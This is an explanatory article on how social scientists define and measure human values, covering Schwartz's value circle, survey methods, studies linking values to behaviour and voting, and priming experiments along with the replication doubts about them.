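# Human values as evaluations: how they guide choice, attraction and norms, and whether software can represent them

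## What social scientists mean by a value

In the social sciences, a value is a standard of what is desirable that people use to judge actions, other people and events across many situations. Common examples are honesty, security, equality and independence. Psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists have used the idea since the first half of the twentieth century. They usually hold that values guide important choices, draw people with similar values together and support a group's norms. More recently, computer scientists have tried to represent values in a form that programs can use.

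Suppose a nurse has two job offers. A large hospital pays more and would put her in charge of a ward. A community clinic pays less, lets her plan her own days and treats people who have few other places to go. Her conviction that people should run their own lives, at work, at home and in politics alike, is what social scientists call a value. The other things that bear on her decision are not values in this sense, though people sometimes call most of them that. She dislikes the hospital's manager, which is an attitude, a judgement of one particular object. She wants to clear a loan by spring, which is a goal. On balance she would rather have the clinic, which is a preference, a ranking of one option above another, with or without a stated reason. Her orderly temperament is a trait. Her colleagues expect anyone who leaves to give two months' notice, and think badly of those who don't. This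 is a norm, a shared rule of behaviour in a group, backed by expectations and often by sanctions.

Values differ from attitudes, traits and preferences. Attitudes and values both involve judging, but an attitude has a specific object, and Steinert (2023) adds in *Psychology and Value* that values matter more to how people see themselves. Traits, like values, last for years, but people treat their values as reasons when they justify a decision. A nurse might explain her tidy notes by her orderliness, but she would hardly defend a decision with it. A preference can exist with no value behind it, as when a builder picks steel over iron on technical grounds, an example from Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*.

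Of the concepts related to values, norms are the hardest to distinguish from them. Williams and Albert, in *Values*, describe a norm as a rule about what particular kinds of people should do in given circumstances, and a value as a standard that depends much less on the situation. A value can support many norms, and a single norm can draw on several values. For example, the rule that a teacher must not show favouritism in grading may rest on equality, honesty and humanitarianism. The distinction is less clear for more general rules. "Be honest" sounds like a norm, but it gives people little direction until they know what counts as honest in the case at hand.

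### The noun and the verb

"Value" is also a verb, and this has caused more trouble than the overlap with neighbouring terms. When the nurse says she values the clinic's offer, she reports an evaluation, the result of judging a particular thing. When she says independence is one of her values, she names a standard by which she judges. Williams and Albert show that the noun can also have either meaning. Someone who says that industrialised countries "place a high value on" formal education reports how people rate education without giving the standard they apply. Someone who says that education is good because it makes an economy more efficient gives the standard.

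Rohan (2000), in *A Rose by Any Name?*, called inconsistent definitions in this field "epidemic". She argued that the research had not produced a synthesis, partly because researchers did not keep "value" the noun separate from "value" the verb. For example, one researcher might ask people how much they value their jobs, another might ask how much security matters to them in life generally, and both would publish on "values". A reader who pools the two results mixes a judgement about a job with a general priority that might explain it.

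According to the Australian psychologist Norman Feather, a person facing a decision judges the possible actions and their likely outcomes against her standards, the general ideas of what is desirable that she already ranks by importance. The clinic's free timetable attracts the nurse because she ranks independence high, while the ward would attract someone who ranks authority higher. Her attraction is specific to this offer and situation, but she brings the same ranking to her next decision. If Feather is right, a study of what values do must measure people's priorities separately from their judgements or choices.

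A value priority is how important a value is to someone relative to that person's other values. A value profile is one person's or group's set of priorities, written as a list of numbers. A value system is a set of values, their priorities and the relations between them.

### Four definitions

The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn wrote in 1951 that a value is a conception of the desirable, explicit or implicit, that an individual or group holds and that influences the actions they choose. He stressed "desirable" as opposed to "desired". The nurse may desire the larger salary and still think it ought not to decide the matter. Williams and Albert report that social scientists widely accepted this definition, but they themselves found it too socialised because it excludes pleasure pursued for its own sake. They preferred to start with a broader definition and narrow it for particular purposes.

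In remarks on values published in a posthumous 1951 collection, the psychologist Kurt Lewin mainly sought to distinguish values from goals. He argued that fairness guides conduct by making some concrete aims attractive and others repellent, and that nobody tries to "reach" fairness as they would a destination. In Steinert's reconstruction of the sequence, someone who values loyalty first notices that a situation involves loyalty, then sees certain actions as loyal and others as disloyal, and only then forms an aim.

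Milton Rokeach, whose 1973 book shaped most of the later psychology of values, defined a value as an enduring belief that some way of behaving or some end state is preferable to its opposite. He thought that everyone holds the same 36 values but that people rank them differently. His list has 18 end states, such as self-respect, and 18 ways of behaving, such as politeness.

Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist whose theory now dominates the field, modified these earlier definitions. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), he defines values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" for a person or other social entity.

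All four men meant something more general than a wish about the matter at hand, something that people apply in many settings. Kluckhohn, Rokeach and Schwartz also ordered values by importance. Rokeach's scheme ranks every value above or below every other one, while Schwartz allows ties. Ties seem closer to experience, because a person can care equally about independence and about helping others and find out only in a hard case that the two conflict.

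They disagree about what sort of thing a value is. Lewin's denial that values are goals looks like a flat contradiction of Schwartz, but much of it is verbal, since Schwartz's goals are so broad that no single act completes them. The gap between a belief and an implicit conception has more serious consequences. If a value is a belief, a researcher can ask for it, and most do, with questionnaires. If people hold some values without ever putting them into words, the researcher has to infer them from conduct. Williams and Albert took the sensible middle position that testimony about one's own values is incomplete but worth having. (A rival view, which comes up much later, looks for values in what people attend to when they choose.)

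The definitions also do not settle whose values they describe. Oyserman (2015), in *Values, Psychology of*, notes that scholars seldom attribute attitudes to a whole society but readily speak of a society's or a party's values, meaning ideals its members share. Schwartz goes further and treats a culture's values as a feature of the society itself, inferred from its institutions, practices and symbols. However, Steinert cites research in which individuals within a society differed from one another more than societies did, so a national average may describe few of the nation's people.

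### Five features, and a sixth

Schwartz and Bilsky (1987), in *Toward a Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values*, drew the common ground together, and their list remains the standard one. Values

1. are beliefs,
2. concern desirable end states or ways of behaving,
3. reach beyond specific situations,
4. guide the selection or evaluation of behaviour, people and events, and
5. stand in an order of relative importance.

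Schwartz says that security and independence are values by this test, while thirst and a preference for blue ties are not. Thirst is a bodily need, not a belief about what is desirable. The preference for blue ties is too narrow, because it applies only to clothes.

In later versions, Schwartz ties the first feature to emotion. For example, people who prize independence grow agitated when something threatens it. He also drops ways of behaving from the second feature, since he found no support for treating them as a separate kind of value. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) adds a sixth feature, that the relative importance of several values guides action. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but at the expense of pleasure, excitement and independence. On this account, whether someone acts depends on the trade-off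 among all the values that bear on the act, each weighted by its relevance to the situation and its importance to the person. Schwartz (2022) also holds that people are seldom aware of this process in everyday decisions, and that values come to mind mainly when an action would serve one cherished value and harm another.

The fourth and sixth features make the theory hard to test. If values guide behaviour by definition, no finding could count against the claim that they do. Researchers can avoid this by identifying a person's values without relying on the behaviour in question, usually by asking the person how important each value is to them, and then testing whether those values guide the behaviour.

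### Ten values in a circle

Researchers can use these features to recognise a value, but not to work out which values there are. Schwartz derived his list from three requirements that every person and society must meet: the needs of people as biological organisms, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the second and third, because groups hold together only if members restrain impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the first and second, because people need mastery as organisms and autonomy in their dealings with others. Schwartz derived ten basic values in this way, each with its own underlying goal.

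| Basic value | What it aims at | More specific values within it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Freedom, creativity, curiosity |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Daring, a varied life |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Ambition, capability |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth |
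| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Social order, family security |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social expectations | Politeness, obedience |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Humility, devoutness |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Honesty, forgiveness, loyalty |
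| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice |

Hedonism's place on the list shows how far Schwartz had moved from Kluckhohn, whose definition had no room for it.

The rows follow the order of Schwartz's circle, where the last value, universalism, sits next to the first, self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. The circle is based on the premise that actions taken in pursuit of one value have consequences that help or hinder the pursuit of others. Values lie side by side if the same actions tend to serve both, and on opposite sides if actions that serve one tend to hinder the other.

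Achievement and power are neighbours. Personal success tends to strengthen a person's position and authority, and authority makes further success easier, so the nurse who takes the hospital ward serves both values. Achievement and benevolence are opposites, because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping people who need it. This conflict is practical rather than logical, and Schwartz says people can and do pursue opposing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

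The values can be grouped into two broad oppositions. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposed to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposed to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

The circle is useful to researchers mainly because it lets them turn a guess about one value into a prediction about all ten. If people who value stimulation are readier to adopt new practices, such as using the internet when it was new, then people who value its neighbours, hedonism and self-direction, should be readier too, and people who value conformity, tradition and security should be more reluctant. Schwartz reports this pattern, which a chance correlation with a single value would be unlikely to produce.

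The evidence for the circle is broad. By 1994 Schwartz had ratings from 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries, and a later count reached 210 samples from 67 countries. He mapped the values with a statistical technique that places them close together when people rate them similarly, and the ten values mostly fell into the predicted regions. Oyserman notes China as an exception in the early data. Most of the early samples consisted of schoolteachers and university students, and Schwartz limits the test to contemporary literate cultures. No one can prove that the list is complete. Researchers in 18 countries added local values that they thought it lacked, and these correlated with the existing ten as expected, but Schwartz left open whether spirituality might be an eleventh value that only some cultures recognise. People can also share this structure and still rank the values differently.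 For example, two people can agree that achievement and benevolence compete but favour different ones.

The boundaries between neighbouring values were always somewhat arbitrary. Schwartz compared the circle of values to the continuum of colours, which one can divide into more or fewer bands. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the circle into 19 values and tested them on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. The data supported the 19 distinctions and largely supported their predicted order. The new list splits self-direction into independence of thought and independence of action; power into dominance over people, control of resources and "face", the protection of one's prestige; and security into the safety of society and the safety of oneself. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for society's stability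 strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not, a difference that a single security score would have hidden. Because the finer values lie on the same circle, researchers can merge neighbours to recover the original ten.

### What would count against the three claims

The claim that values guide choice means that people's standing priorities help decide what they do when something important is at stake. Evidence would count against this claim if the importance people assign to a value, measured beforehand, did not predict their later choices, or added nothing to predictions based on their circumstances and other people's expectations. A correlation alone would not establish the claim, since people may adjust their professed values to fit what they have already done. The stronger test is to change a value's importance, or bring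 it to mind, and see whether choices change. Oyserman describes persistent doubts about whether values have any causal influence on behaviour, and concludes that they do when something makes them salient, but not necessarily otherwise. If so, the claim holds, but in a much narrower form than the phrase "guiding principles" suggests.

Values may also draw people to one another. Testing this claim requires separating actual value similarity, meaning how closely two people's profiles match, from perceived similarity, meaning how closely one of them believes they match. According to Oyserman, people distrust those they suspect of holding different values, partly because they think values reveal what a person will do. But these suspicions can be wrong. If liking followed perceived similarity regardless of the actual match, beliefs about values would explain the attraction, unless liking had produced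 those beliefs. It would also count against the claim if friends grew alike only after they met, or if a school or workplace had brought them together for other reasons.

Williams and Albert state that values supply the grounds on which people accept or reject particular norms. Evidence against this claim would be that people follow a norm as faithfully when it conflicts with their values as when it expresses them, or that norms change while values do not. Conformity complicates the test because it is itself one of the ten values, and someone who prizes it may follow almost any local rule. Researchers therefore have to test whether the values a norm expresses help explain compliance beyond a general wish to fit in. Williams and Albert also recommend identifying a group's values by watching what it praises and punishes. This works well for describing the group, but values inferred from its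 sanctions cannot then serve as independent evidence of why the group has those sanctions.

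## Survey evidence on values and choices

Most of the evidence on whether values guide choice comes from questionnaires. People do quite different tasks in the three best-known ones, which affects what anyone can conclude from the scores.

### Three questionnaires

Rokeach had people rank his 18 end states, which he called terminal values, and then his 18 ways of behaving, or instrumental values, by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. Ranking makes the scores depend on one another, because anyone who moves freedom up the list must move something else down. In 1993 Keith Gibbins and Iain Walker questioned whether two people who rank the same word have the same thing in mind.

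Schwartz had people rate values instead. His Schwartz Value Survey has 57 items, each with a short explanation, and a scale from −1 to 7. A rating of 7 means supreme importance, 6 very important, 3 important and 0 not important, while −1 marks a value that the respondent opposes. The scale has more points for endorsing a value than for opposing it because people endorse most of the values on any such list. Respondents first read the items and pick out the values that matter most and least to them, to anchor both ends of the scale. The scores for the ten basic values come from 45 of the 57 items.

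The Portrait Values Questionnaire, also by Schwartz, measures values indirectly. Respondents read 40 short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". One portrait might describe a woman who likes to do things in her own original way, and a respondent who says this woman is very much like her scores high on self-direction. Schwartz designed the questionnaire mainly for children aged 11 to 14, but it also works with adults.

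Much of the large-scale evidence comes from a version with only 21 portraits, which the European Social Survey, a recurring survey of attitudes, puts to tens of thousands of people. Three portraits measure universalism and two measure each of the other values. With so few portraits per value, the scores are noisy. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) cites reliabilities between 0.40 and 0.72, where 1 would mean that the portraits measure a value without error. This noise shrinks correlations. If a behaviour is recorded perfectly, its observed correlation with a value is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.40 would show up as 0.28 if the reliability were 0.50.

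### Why researchers centre the ratings

People also use rating scales differently. Some give almost everything a 5 or a 6, while others seldom go above 4. Suppose that Ana rates benevolence 6 and Ben rates it 5. Ana seems to care more about it. But her average rating across all the items is 5.5, and his is 3.5. To compare their priorities, researchers subtract each person's own average from each of that person's ratings:

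centred score = rating − the person's mean rating

Ana's centred score for benevolence is 0.5 and Ben's is 1.5. Benevolence is therefore a higher priority for Ben, though he rated it lower than Ana did. Centring fits the theory, in which a value's relative importance guides action. Rankings don't need centring, because everyone's average rank is the same.

Centring treats a high average as a habit of answering, so if Ana really does care more than Ben about nearly everything, the centred scores don't show it. Centred scores also depend on one another, much as ranks do. A person's ten scores add up to zero, apart from small deviations because some values have more items than others. A behaviour that correlates positively with one centred value must therefore correlate negatively with at least one other. Some of the negative correlations in this literature result from this arithmetic, so it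 matters which values they fall on.

For the same reason, researchers cannot usefully put all ten centred scores into one regression, a statistical model that estimates each value's contribution while holding the others constant. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen used centred scores to examine values one at a time and raw scores to examine all ten together, because a regression with all ten already adjusts for each person's general level of rating.

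### Testing the circle

Researchers usually test Schwartz's circle with the mapping technique he used, multidimensional scaling. A computer program turns the correlations among the survey items into a flat map. The researcher then checks whether the items for each value fall into one wedge, and whether the wedges come in the predicted order. The program places the items without using the theory, which makes a good match impressive. But the researcher has some freedom in where to draw the boundaries between the wedges.

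In confirmatory factor analysis, a stricter method, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which value, then calculates how well the observed correlations fit that grouping. Schwartz and colleagues used both methods to check whether their 19 values were distinct, and relied on the maps for their order.

In 2012, Schwartz counted more than 300 samples from over 80 countries that supported the circle. It fits some places less well than others. In samples from post-communist countries, universalism and security, which usually lie far apart, have clustered together. A high security score in such samples may mean something different than it does in France or Sweden, and a different correlation with behaviour could reflect that.

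The circle also yields predictions about behaviour. In *Value Priorities and Behavior*, Schwartz describes two habits of earlier research. Some researchers picked a few values that they expected to matter and ignored the rest, while others correlated a long list of values with whatever they were studying and discussed the results that came out significant. He proposed relating the whole system of values to each behaviour. If θ is a value's position on the circle, and θ₀ is the position of the value that a behaviour mainly expresses, the correlation between value and behaviour should follow a wave:

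r(θ) = a + b · cos(θ − θ₀)

Here a is the average correlation and b is the height of the wave. The correlation with churchgoing should be highest for tradition, fall through the neighbouring values on either side, and be lowest on the opposite side of the circle, around hedonism and stimulation.

Schwartz and Butenko (2014), in *Values and behavior*, tested this prediction in Russia with the 19 values. They chose in advance behaviours likely to express each value. Eighteen of the 19 values correlated more positively with their own behaviours than with any others. Every value correlated negatively with the behaviours that expressed opposing values, and the correlations came close to the predicted wave in almost all cases. If the scores are centred, some correlations must be negative, but they need not fall on the opposite side of the circle, so the result supports the idea that behaviour reflects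 a trade-off between competing values.

It is less clear how much this evidence supports the claim that values guide choice, because the behaviours sound so much like the values. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen give the example of an item about doing risky things for the thrill of it, which counts as behaviour that expresses the value of stimulation. Someone who likes to think of herself as daring will probably score high on both the value and the behaviour. Her answers agree partly because she gave both with the same self-image in mind.

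### How strong the links are

Most correlations between values and behaviour are weak to moderate, and they vary a good deal from one value to another. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so two measures with a correlation of 0.3 share 9 per cent of their variation.

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, ran three studies of common, recurrent behaviours, using self-reports and reports from people who knew the respondents. These observers do not share the respondent's wish to look consistent. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. The behaviours were also related to one another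 in much the same way as the values were.

Bardi and Schwartz suspect that norms explain why some values predict behavior more strongly than others. Most people help a colleague who has dropped a stack of papers, whether or not they rank benevolence high, because others expect it of them. No comparable pressure makes people take up parachuting, so those who do are mostly people who like excitement. This explanation is plausible, and further findings in the same studies were consistent with it. But it could also be used to explain almost any weak correlation after the fact. To test it, researchers have to measure how strong a norm is separately from how weakly the value predicts behavior.

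A single correlation can also mislead because it averages over everyone. Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, proposed that a value hardly affects people who think it unimportant. They tested this in a large and varied sample with quantile correlations, which here estimate how strongly a value and a behaviour are related at different levels of the value's importance. The correlations were stronger among people to whom the value mattered more. This held for behaviours picked to express particular values and for behaviours that circumstances constrain heavily, such as the share of spending that goes on clothes and shoes.

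If they are right, the usual weak correlations combine people for whom a value is a guiding principle with people who barely consider it. Someone who ranks tradition near the bottom has no reason to avoid traditional things, and may or may not go to a church wedding depending on who invites him. The claim about choice then becomes narrower and more believable, namely that people's most important values predict their behaviour better than their other values do. But the behaviours were again self-reported, so a person who overstates how much tradition matters to her may also overstate how often she observes it.

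In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues (2024) related the values of between 2,333 and 3,135 Australian adults, depending on the analysis, to their behaviour one and two years later. Highly important values correlated significantly more strongly with later behaviour than less important ones did. The pattern also held for the correlations of tradition and universalism with donations to charity. Donations are a better test than most behaviours because they cost money and the survey item doesn't restate the value. Of the studies of everyday behaviour, this one comes closest to what the claim requires, because it measured people's priorities beforehand.

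The Values Project (2023), an Australian research programme, sums up the field as finding low correlations but meaningful differences between people who score high and low on a value. One of its examples, in the University of Western Australia's *Values influence where we spend our time and money*, is that people who put stimulation and hedonism first spend more on alcohol, tobacco and gambling than others do. Julie Lee suggests there that a bad habit may be harder to break when it fulfils a value. That may be true, but the spending figures fit equally well with habits shaping the values people report. For example, someone who has enjoyed gambling for twenty years has good reason to tell a researcher that pleasure and excitement matter to him.

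### Voting in twenty countries

Voting is a good test because it is a real choice of some importance and a researcher can describe it without relying on the voter's account of what it meant. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen studied 20,464 people from 20 countries who had answered the 2014 European Social Survey and had voted in their last national election. The respondents said only which party they had voted for. The parties' positions came from a separate survey, in which around ten political scientists per country rated each party from 0 to 10.

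The ratings placed parties on economic policy, from left to right, and on cultural policy, from those that favour wider personal freedoms to those that favour traditional morality, authority and the nation. A third rating measured populism by how much a party attacks elites. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen registered their hypotheses before the analysis. They counted a hypothesis as confirmed only if the value predicted the vote both on its own and alongside the other nine. The percentages below give the share of variation within countries that the ten values together explained. Those in the first column are adjusted for age and gender.

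| Party position | Values that predicted the vote | All voters | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural | Universalism (liberal); security, conformity and tradition (traditional) | 8% | 5% | 13% |
| Economic | Universalism (left); power (right) | 4% | 3% | 10% |
| Anti-elite | Low universalism and high security | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Eight per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. If both scores followed a bell curve, about 59 out of 100 people whose values placed them in the more traditional half of voters would have voted for a party in the more traditional half, compared with 41 out of 100 people in the less traditional half. Values are far from determining votes, but this link is strong for research on values. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen compare it with results for more than two hundred self-reported behaviours, of which only religious ones, such as praying, were as strongly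 linked to values.

Several values stopped predicting votes once the model included the others. People who prize self-direction did vote for culturally liberal parties, but this was because they also tend to prize universalism, its neighbour on the circle. Measuring self-direction alone would have suggested an influence that the data do not support. Benevolence and achievement lost their predictive power in the economic results in the same way.

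The link was also stronger when a party emphasized cultural issues. People who valued security more highly voted for clearly more traditional parties when these issues were prominent (a slope of 0.39), but the relation was close to zero and slightly negative when they were not (−0.09). This makes sense if people need to know what a party stands for before they can vote according to their values, which would also fit the stronger links among graduates. But contrary to the hypothesis, universalism predicted an economically left-wing vote less well when economic issues were prominent.

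The results from the six post-communist countries in the sample are the hardest to reconcile with a general theory. People who valued tradition, conformity and security tended to vote for the economic right in western Europe but for the economic left in the post-communist countries. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen suggest that these left-leaning voters may want to conserve a past in which the state provided more. If so, the same value leads to opposite votes because the traditions differ. The theory would still hold, but it would be much less useful to anyone predicting a vote from a value profile without knowing the country's history.

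### Are values only justifications?

All this evidence could also be explained by people acting from habit, skill or circumstance and then citing whatever value makes the action look good. The sociologist Ann Swidler gave the best-known version of this objection in *Culture in Action* (1986). She argued that culture provides a "tool kit" of habits, skills and styles, and that people build their lives around what they already know how to do. On her account, poor and middle-class people often want much the same things but have learned different ways of getting them, so values would explain little of the difference in how they live.

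In the late 1980s, the social psychologists Connie Kristiansen and Mark Zanna made a related argument about attitudes. They held that people on opposite sides of an issue appeal to different values to defend positions they already have. For example, an opponent of a new motorway might talk about nature and a supporter about prosperity, though neither based their position on a value. A survey would still find that values and attitudes are correlated.

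Stephen Vaisey, another sociologist, replied in 2009 that both sides were partly right. As Swidler would expect, American teenagers in interviews could not state clear principles by which they judged right and wrong. But when a survey gave them a short list of ways to decide what to do in a hard case, their choice strongly predicted their later behaviour. Vaisey concluded that people are bad at putting their moral commitments into words but can recognise them, and that these commitments motivate action whether or not people can defend them. On this view, a questionnaire may be a better guide to values than a long conversation. This also gives some support to the indirect method of the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

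In *Using Culture and Identities to Improve Models of Action*, a dissertation that Vaisey supervised, Miles (2015) extended the reply from moral choices to Schwartz's values. He related values to 15 self-reported behaviours in 25 European countries, in areas as different as family life and religion. To make the comparison fairer, he used propensity scores, which estimate from people's backgrounds how likely they are to hold a given priority, and compared people with similar scores. Values still predicted behaviour in all the areas he examined, but which behaviours they predicted depended on the country.

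Miles then ran an online task in which people decided how many tickets to give away. Some decided under cognitive load, with a second demand on their attention that left them less able to deliberate. He concluded that self-transcendence values work through fast, automatic mental processes. If he is right, at least some of the effect does not depend on people stopping to think of a respectable reason. But because the task varied mental load and not values, it gives stronger evidence about how values might influence giving than about whether they do.

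The justification argument is strongest against surveys that ask about values and attitudes in the same sitting. It is weaker when the behaviour comes a year or two later, as with the donations that Lake and colleagues recorded, because people can hardly be justifying something they haven't done yet. But even then it remains possible, since a person who already gives to charity may profess universalism because of that giving, and keep giving out of habit. To rule this out, a researcher has to control for earlier behaviour and test whether values predict a change in it.

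### The direction of cause

Swidler's objection is one form of a more general problem, that behaviour can shape values. The nurse who chose the community clinic may come to prize independence after several years of planning her own days. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, who measured values after the election, describe someone who votes for a party because its leader has a nice voice, notices that the party campaigns hard for environmental regulation, and gradually comes to think that nature matters. This would produce the same correlation between values and votes as people voting according to their values. It would also explain why the correlation is stronger for parties that make their cultural positions plain, since their voters have more to learn from them.

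Upbringing can also produce both the value and the behaviour. A child of religious parents may learn both to respect tradition and to go to church every week, and keep going because her friends are there. Researchers can adjust for influences like the parents' religion only if they measured them, whether they use ordinary regression or propensity scores.

Measuring the same people repeatedly helps researchers investigate whether values influence behaviour, behaviour influences values, or both. In *Reciprocal relations across time between basic values and value-expressive behaviors*, Vecchione, Döring and colleagues tracked children's values and the behaviours that express them over six months. This design allows researchers to test whether a child's initial values predict later changes in her behaviour, and whether her initial behaviour predicts later changes in her values. As their title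 indicates, Vecchione and colleagues describe the relations as reciprocal. This fits neither a theory in which influence runs only from values to behaviour nor one in which values have no effect on behaviour. However, a new friend or a change of teacher during those six months could have altered a child's values first and her behaviour later, without one causing the other, and an experiment is needed to separate these possibilities.

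## Experiments that activate or change a value

A value guides a choice only if it matters to the person, something in the situation brings it to mind, it makes one option more attractive than the others, and the person then chooses that option. The nurse may rank independence above everything else and still take the hospital job if she spends the week of her decision worrying about her loan. This is why Oyserman says the influence of values depends on their salience.

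Surveys mostly record how important a value is to people and what they do, rather than the steps in between. In an experiment, researchers can bring a value to mind, or change how important it is, and see whether behaviour changes. If they assign treatments at random, upbringing and old habits should not differ systematically between the groups.

In *Values, Valences, and Choice*, Feather (1995) studied attraction, the step between values and choice. He had 239 university students complete the Schwartz Value Survey and then respond to ten hypothetical dilemmas, each with two courses of action that appealed to different values. The students rated how attractive they found each course, which Feather called its valence, and said which they would choose. Their values were related to the valences, and both were related to their choices, in a pattern that fitted the two broad oppositions of Schwartz's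 circle.

These results are consistent with the idea that values make options attractive and people choose what attracts them. But Feather measured the students' values without changing them, so the evidence is correlational. A student might lean towards one course for some other reason and then rate it as more attractive. The students had also just rated several dozen values, which probably made those values easier to think of than usual. Their choices were hypothetical, so nothing depended on their answers. Feather, Norman and Worsley (1998), in *Values and valences*, asked similar questions about food of 464 people who had picked up a survey in Adelaide supermarkets, but these choices were hypothetical too.

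### Bringing a value to mind

Psychologists often activate a value by priming, which means exposing people to words or tasks connected with an idea so that they think of it more readily. In *Motivated Decision Making*, Verplanken and Holland (2002) primed environmental values and then had people choose between consumer products. The prime made people pay more attention to environmental information and give it more weight, so they chose more environmentally friendly products.

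This happened only if the values were also central to the self, meaning part of the person's idea of who she is. Most people approve of clean rivers, but the environment is central only to the smaller number who would mention it if asked what sort of person they are. Verplanken and Holland concluded that a value must be both central and active to affect a choice. A shopper who cares deeply about the environment may still buy the wasteful washing machine because she is thinking about the price, and a reminder about the environment gives an indifferent shopper no reason to change his mind.

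The prime affected only people for whom environmental values were central, which makes it less likely that it worked by hinting at what the experimenters wanted. Such a hint might also have influenced people who cared little about the environment. However, people who care about the environment may be quicker to notice a hint, and they probably know more about the products. Verplanken and Holland could not remove these differences because they could assign the prime but not the centrality of the values.

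Verplanken and Holland ran six studies, not all of them about shopping. In one, people who had acted against their values in an unrelated setting then made choices in line with those values, as though to make up for it. In another, drawing people's attention to themselves led those with central altruistic values to donate in keeping with them. The measure of centrality also predicted how people voted, which Verplanken and Holland used to show that it measured something different from attitudes. The voting result is a correlation, like the survey results, but in the donation study the experimenters changed where people's attention was directed and saw an effect on donations.

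The findings would also explain why Lee and colleagues found in their survey that values predict behaviour better among people who consider them important. In a later study with Trafimow and other colleagues, *Different selves, different values* (2009), Verplanken and Holland found that people who thought about themselves while taking in a set of values spontaneously grouped them into individualistic and relational ones. This supports the idea that people organise values around the self, though it is not an independent replication of the results on choice.

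### Priming opposite sides of the circle

If values compete as Schwartz's circle implies, activating one should encourage behaviour that expresses it and discourage behaviour that expresses an opposing value. *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) tested this in four priming experiments with students at Cardiff University. Each experiment randomly assigned students to work with words for one value, words for an opposing value, or neutral words such as the names of furniture.

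In the first of these experiments, 116 students unscrambled sentences and then compared themselves with the average student on 40 traits. Maio and colleagues expected tradition, which includes humility, to make the ratings more modest, and stimulation to make them less so. Next they gave 58 students a leaky pen and some sticky old crayons, with cleaning wipes within reach, and recorded how soon each student cleaned up or asked for a new pen. Another 60 students took a quiz and said which answers they would like to know more about. In the last experiment, 107 students searched for hidden words for five minutes. A researcher then told them he had run out of money and asked them to take part in further studies without pay.

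| Behaviour | Value expected to encourage it | Value expected to discourage it | After encouraging value | After neutral words | After discouraging value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering self-ratings on negative traits | Stimulation | Tradition | 121.4 | 116.6 | 109.6 |
| Cleaning up early (scored 1 to 4) | Security | Self-direction | 3.21 | 2.84 | 2.30 |
| Share of unknown answers the student wanted | Self-direction | Security | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
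| Hidden words found (standardised) | Achievement | Benevolence | 0.71 | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Unpaid time offered (standardised) | Benevolence | Achievement | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.73 |

The averages fall in the predicted order in every row. The last two rows are the most convincing because the same two primes had opposite effects on two behaviours. A prime that only improved students' mood or effort should have increased both.

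The individual comparisons are less secure. For cleanliness and curiosity, the two value groups differed significantly, but neither differed significantly from the neutral group by the usual two-sided test. Maio and colleagues noted that two of the four comparisons with the neutral group would pass a one-sided test, which they considered justified because they had predicted the direction. The effect on modesty appeared only for negative traits, as the primes did not significantly change how highly students rated themselves on positive ones.

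The behaviours could also express other values. Someone may reach for a wipe because her hands are sticky, or to be polite to the next person who uses the desk. Maio and colleagues acknowledged this problem and relied on the pattern being consistent across experiments.

In the last two experiments, the students probably noticed the value words. They spent several minutes memorising them next to adjectives such as "excellent" and "perfect", and the experimenter then explained how the words fell into categories. The procedure may therefore have made the values seem better as well as bringing them to mind. It may also have suggested to some students that the experimenter wanted them to be helpful. Maio and colleagues questioned every participant about such suspicions, and in the last experiment they excluded five people who voiced them. This was sensible, but it would miss anyone who guessed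 the purpose and did not admit it.

### Do priming effects replicate?

Psychologists have become much more sceptical of priming since 2009, because other laboratories could not reproduce several well-known effects. One of these failures is directly relevant to the results for achievement, because Maio and colleagues took their word search from the original experiment. In that 2001 experiment, by the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues, people found more words after exposure to words such as "succeed". *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (Harris, Coburn and colleagues, 2013) repeated the work with 98 people and found no benefit. A second attempt, with 66 people, included a five-minute delay, which Bargh's group had found to strengthen the effect, and again found no benefit.

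Their experiments did not repeat Maio and colleagues' longer memorising task, so they do not show whether that version works. But they remove much of the earlier evidence that made its success seem likely.

*From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was more favourable to priming. It pooled 133 studies that measured what people did after incidentally seeing words. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation, and it was larger when people valued the behaviour or goal. This fits Verplanken and Holland's claim that activation works through what people already care about. The average will be too high if researchers publish their successes more readily than their failures, though Weingarten and colleagues found only slight signs of that.

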